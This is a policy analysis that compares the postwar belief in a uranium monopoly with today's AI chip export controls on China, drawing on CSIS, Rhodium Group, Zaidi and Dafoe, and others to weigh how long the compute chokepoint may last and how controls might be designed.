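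Once the weights are public, the number of chips matters because it limits how many copies someone can run. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Stored as one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 14 H100s, so one copy could run on two servers without exceeding the treaty's limit of 16. Someone with 100,000 H100s could run more than 6,000 copies.

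## Where the comparison between uranium and chips holds and fails

The uranium case is a good guide to how people misjudge a concentrated supply, but a poorer one to how fast the supply of chips will spread, because countries find uranium ore but have to learn to make chips. The table shows how well each premise of the 1946 argument holds for uranium and for chips.

| Premise | Uranium, 1946 to 1966 | AI chips in 2026 |
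|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do without the material | True, even for hydrogen bombs | True, but a given ability takes less compute every year |
| The best grade comes from few places | Largely true | True |
| Inferior supply can wait | False, because the Soviet Union was already mining poor ore | Doubtful, because Huawei links large numbers of weaker chips |
| The controlling body will learn of new supply first | Untested, though Groves's letter did not mention Saxony | Uncertain for factories in China |
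| Unlawful activity is easy to recognise | Doubtful where uranium was a by-product | True of large data centres but not of small ones |

### Published comparisons

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1943 to 1951 for lessons about AI. Most of their lessons concern politics, such as how a radical proposal can become official policy. They caution that this is a single case, whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and they list several differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. AI also had far more commercial uses by 2021 than atomic energy had in the 1940s, and its developers' activities seemed harder to verify.

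Their history also records that in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised the Secretary of War that the United States could not monopolise raw materials in future, and that other countries could catch up within four years. Both men later sat on Acheson's committee. Their advice was about a national monopoly, not an international agency, but it shows that the government had heard a less confident view than Groves's before the war ended.

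In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, for instance when it shows why an old policy would not work for AI. Following Zaidi and Dafoe, Hatz attributes the Baruch Plan's loss of support to the Cold War, sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics, and does not list the abundance of uranium as a cause.

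Other writers disagree about which nuclear material a chip resembles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium" and likens chipmaking to enrichment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens chips to uranium and the training of a model to enrichment. The choice matters because the discoveries of the 1950s showed that uranium ore was more plentiful than assumed, while enrichment plants stayed rare for decades. Enrichment is therefore the more encouraging precedent for controlling chips. It also seems closer to chipmaking than mining does, since both are difficult industrial processes that a few organisations dominate. But centrifuges eventually made enrichment easier to hide, so the precedent is only partly reassuring.

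Critics of the comparison often object that chips have too many uses. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that bombs and language models both need finite physical inputs, but finds no division in AI as sharp as the one between civil and military nuclear programmes. A forum post, *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, points out that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. But the line between civil and military nuclear uses was less sharp than these critics suggest. According to Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay, and governments had to negotiate it.

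### Three mistakes that could recur

Groves's 97 per cent described the output of existing mines in 1945 and was a poor guide to who would have uranium ten years later. Market share figures for chips can mislead in the same way. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the company had about 95 per cent of China's market before export controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). An analyst at Hutong Research told Kok, Yew and Ng (*Jensen Huang is back*, 2026) that its share was down to 55 per cent by 2025. The fall shows how quickly a dominant seller can lose a market, but much of it came from American restrictions and Chinese buying policy, so it doesn't mean that Chinese chips are now as good as Nvidia's.

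People still wrongly assume that uranium is scarce. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the concentration of chipmaking is temporary, then contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which it says depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) more cautiously calls nuclear materials "unevenly distributed around the world", which is correct, although many countries have some.

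A second mistake is to track only the best ore or chips. The CIA thought the Soviet Union's lack of rich ore would hold back its bomb, and an analyst who counts only leading chips might similarly underestimate China. However, inferior chips are a less complete substitute than inferior ore was. Once refined, uranium from Central Asia was the same metal as uranium from the Congo. A developer who replaces one Nvidia B300 with seven of Huawei's flagship chips still has seven slower chips, which need more electricity and have to exchange data with one another.

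Scarcity attracts new suppliers. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's guaranteed prices set off a uranium boom, and the shortage of AI chips gives Chinese manufacturers a similar incentive. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Chinese firms can sell almost anything they can make, even if it would lose to Nvidia's products in an open market. The incentive may last longer for chips than it did for uranium, because AI chips have many private buyers, whereas the uranium boom faded when one government had enough metal for its weapons.

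### Finding ore and learning to make chips

A farmer could find a uranium deposit in 1949, but a lithography machine has to be built. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes a 2015 Chinese industrial roadmap that set targets of making immersion lithography machines before 2025 and extreme ultraviolet ones before 2030. China is behind on both targets.

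China has done better in other parts of the industry. In a 2024 review cited by CSIS, Bernstein Research expected the country to beat its 2015 goals for chip design and manufacturing but possibly miss those for equipment and materials. A segment's complexity predicted its progress better than the presence of export controls did.

Chipmaking knowledge can also spread, because engineers can take it to another company or country. CSIS cites a Dutch newspaper's report that a former ASML employee who stole trade secrets now works for Huawei. A uranium discovery in France, by contrast, does not help a country that has no uranium. Once a country has learned to make advanced chips, it can build more factories without the geological limits on mining. The chip chokepoint may therefore last longer than the uranium one did, but be harder to restore once it breaks.

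### Falling needs and a moving frontier

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares compute, which largely determines what an AI system can do, with the quantity of fissile material, which influences a weapon's yield. The comparison holds at any one time but fails over several years, because the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls by roughly two-thirds a year. The uranium needed for a bomb changed slowly, because it depended on physics and a few industrial processes. If it had fallen as fast as compute does, the 24 tonnes needed for the Nagasaki bomb would have become about 100 kilograms by 1950. That is less than a drum of yellowcake holds, and no inspection of mines could have prevented the loss of such a small amount.

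Chips are also easier to control because they wear out and newer ones overtake them, while uranium stays usable. Uranium metal from 1945 could still fuel a reactor today, so any that the Combined Development Trust failed to secure was a permanent loss. CSIS writes that Huawei once stockpiled several years' worth of American chips. Such a stockpile helps a company through a shortage, but its value falls as competitors buy better chips. Stockpiled chipmaking machines are more worrying, because a factory can use them for many years to make new chips.

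A government may also care less about whether its rival has AI than about who has more of it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, but they saw no obvious plateau for AI. The first Soviet bomb immediately ended the American monopoly, whereas a Chinese model that matches last year's best American one doesn't end the American lead if newer American models are better. Chip controls can therefore help by delaying a rival, even if they never stop it. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026), which is critical of the controls, observes that the debate has moved from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it.

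The performance gap created by export controls may not last very long. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that such a gap will persist. However, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030, which suggests that the gap will last through this decade.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

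Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to make its own. Supporters reply that China was going to do that anyway. Separating China's wish for self-sufficiency from its success in achieving it makes the dispute easier to follow.

China sought self-sufficiency in semiconductors before the export controls began. CSIS traces this goal to a 2006 science plan that called for it and to the 2015 roadmap. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours controls, makes the same point (FDD 2025). The uranium case is similar in this respect, since the Soviet government ordered uranium mining before the Trust existed.

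American controls strengthened China's wish to do without American technology. In April 2018 the United States barred sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, which CSIS describes as a massive shock to Chinese leaders. The following year the memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people, including some from its suppliers, to work full-time on removing American technology from its supply chain. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future ones.

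Evidence that controls produced faster progress is weaker. CSIS found that research spending by China's eight largest listed equipment makers grew very rapidly both before and after the controls, with some slowing after 2021. In 2023 Chinese firms still supplied only 9.6 per cent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China, or about 15 per cent by another estimate. China came to dominate solar cells without US controls on the equipment used to make them. Solar cells are much simpler than chips, though, so the comparison shows only that a country can become self-sufficient without being cut off.

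*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, also from CSIS, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, reaches a different conclusion. It describes an "all-out" Chinese effort in response to the controls and calls them a short-term palliative. Its best example is Huawei, which seemed finished when it lost access to American technology in 2019 but had new products with advanced chips by 2024. It also cites ChangXin Memory Technologies and the growth of China's share of the world memory market from almost nothing to 5 per cent in five years. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* adds a plausible mechanism. The Chinese government has reportedly told companies to buy domestic equipment even when it is less advanced, which gives local suppliers customers they would otherwise have lost.

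Trade figures suggest that China first responded by buying elsewhere. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) compared monthly exports covered by American controls with exports of other products and to other destinations. American chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by an average of 66 per cent, and those from the European Union more than doubled. Chinese factories gained capacity this way but still depended on foreign machines.

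Continued access can also help China catch up. Chiu argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (2026) that American and allied companies speed China's development of new lithography machines by continuing to service equipment there. Emily Harding, a CSIS analyst, said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

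On balance, controls have made China try harder, but nobody has shown that it has progressed faster than it would have with full access to foreign chips, machines and expertise. The immediate harm to Chinese developers is much clearer. Kok and colleagues report that after the November 2026 rule on remote access, Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans.

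The policy question also depends on how much a faster Chinese effort would matter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, estimates the ratio of US compute to Chinese firms' compute under two policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent compute from large American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
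| Strict enforcement against rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If strict enforcement makes Chinese output grow quickly, as the critics argue, the American lead would be larger in 2027 than under the looser policy with slow growth, and the same in 2030, at fivefold. On these estimates, the critics' argument does not refute the case for controls before 2030. Their argument is stronger after 2030, when China would have a large chip industry that no foreign government could restrict.

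### Rules for a weakening chokepoint

A government that expects its control over chips to weaken could give each restriction an expiry or review date, so that officials have to check whether the chokepoint still exists. But a predictable timetable helps the other side prepare. CSIS notes that the American government has said since 2022 that it would update its controls annually, and that Chinese chipmakers bought foreign machines before each expected tightening. By July 2024 ASML's chief executive was telling investors that these customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. If the government announces an expiry date, buyers who can wait for it have less reason to make concessions. Putting any new restrictions into effect immediately after each scheduled review would leave less time for stockpiling but would not reduce the incentive.

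Frequent shifts in American policy have also made it hard for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to plan, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

Thresholds can change too. In 1946 the Board of Consultants wrote that possible advances in bomb design required "constant reconsideration of the dividing line" between safe and dangerous materials, in a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote. An AI threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise as their training runs grow, while one meant to cover a fixed dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. A single number cannot do both for long, so a law would need two thresholds or a clear choice between the aims. The falling threshold is harder to defend politically, since each revision brings in more companies that have done nothing new.

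Someone also has to measure the supply, and the CIA's error over Soviet ore shows that counting known supply is not enough. A useful survey would estimate how much inferior supply might become available, at what cost and how soon. Groves's letter did this in outline, but he kept it secret. If an independent body published such estimates for chips, with their margins of error, governments would find it harder to rely on outdated information. Such a body might also be less exposed to industry pressure than a government agency. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security.

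Such a body would need access, which was what the Soviet Union feared most in 1946. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. This worry is plausible because *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack AI infrastructure, as Hatz explains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bring nearly all AI chips into declared sites, which would make them much easier to count but would also let rivals know where more of a country's chips were. Chips with better built-in security might one day make this consolidation unnecessary, according to the paper.

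Chatham House prefers to combine several control points. It suggests limiting training compute, controlling who may run a model and at what scale, and checking who uses advanced systems through the cloud. An evader would have to get around all three. The United States is already moving toward this approach. American Action Forum's *Beyond chips* describes controls that now cover chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and, in 2026, foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) similarly concludes from the Baruch Plan that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

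Extra layers of control help less if they share a weakness. Neither the controls on running models nor the checks on cloud customers apply once someone installs a downloadable model on their own chips. Most of the layers also rely on the United States and a few allies continuing to cooperate, and Chatham House concedes that unilateral rules leave gaps between countries. The surge in equipment exports that Bonnet and colleagues measured is an example of such a gap, though Japan and the Netherlands introduced some controls of their own in 2023.

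The remaining possibility is to use the lead while it lasts. AI Frontiers says export controls provide a window of time and that the question is how to use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that stronger controls would let governments decide later whether to use the "chokehold on compute" to support an international agency. But waiting is risky if the lead shrinks. In Rhodium Group's looser scenario, the American advantage peaks in 2027, which leaves little time to negotiate a treaty.

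A lead is also an awkward basis for an agreement. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable. Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of steps in the Baruch Plan a "hidden" American veto, because the United States could have backed out after the survey of Soviet resources without giving up much. A modern proposal could avoid this by having the leading country make a substantial concession early, such as opening its own data centres to inspectors before asking China to do so.

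The United States could also offer chips in return for restraint, but that offer may be losing its appeal. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips to enter China from Hong Kong.
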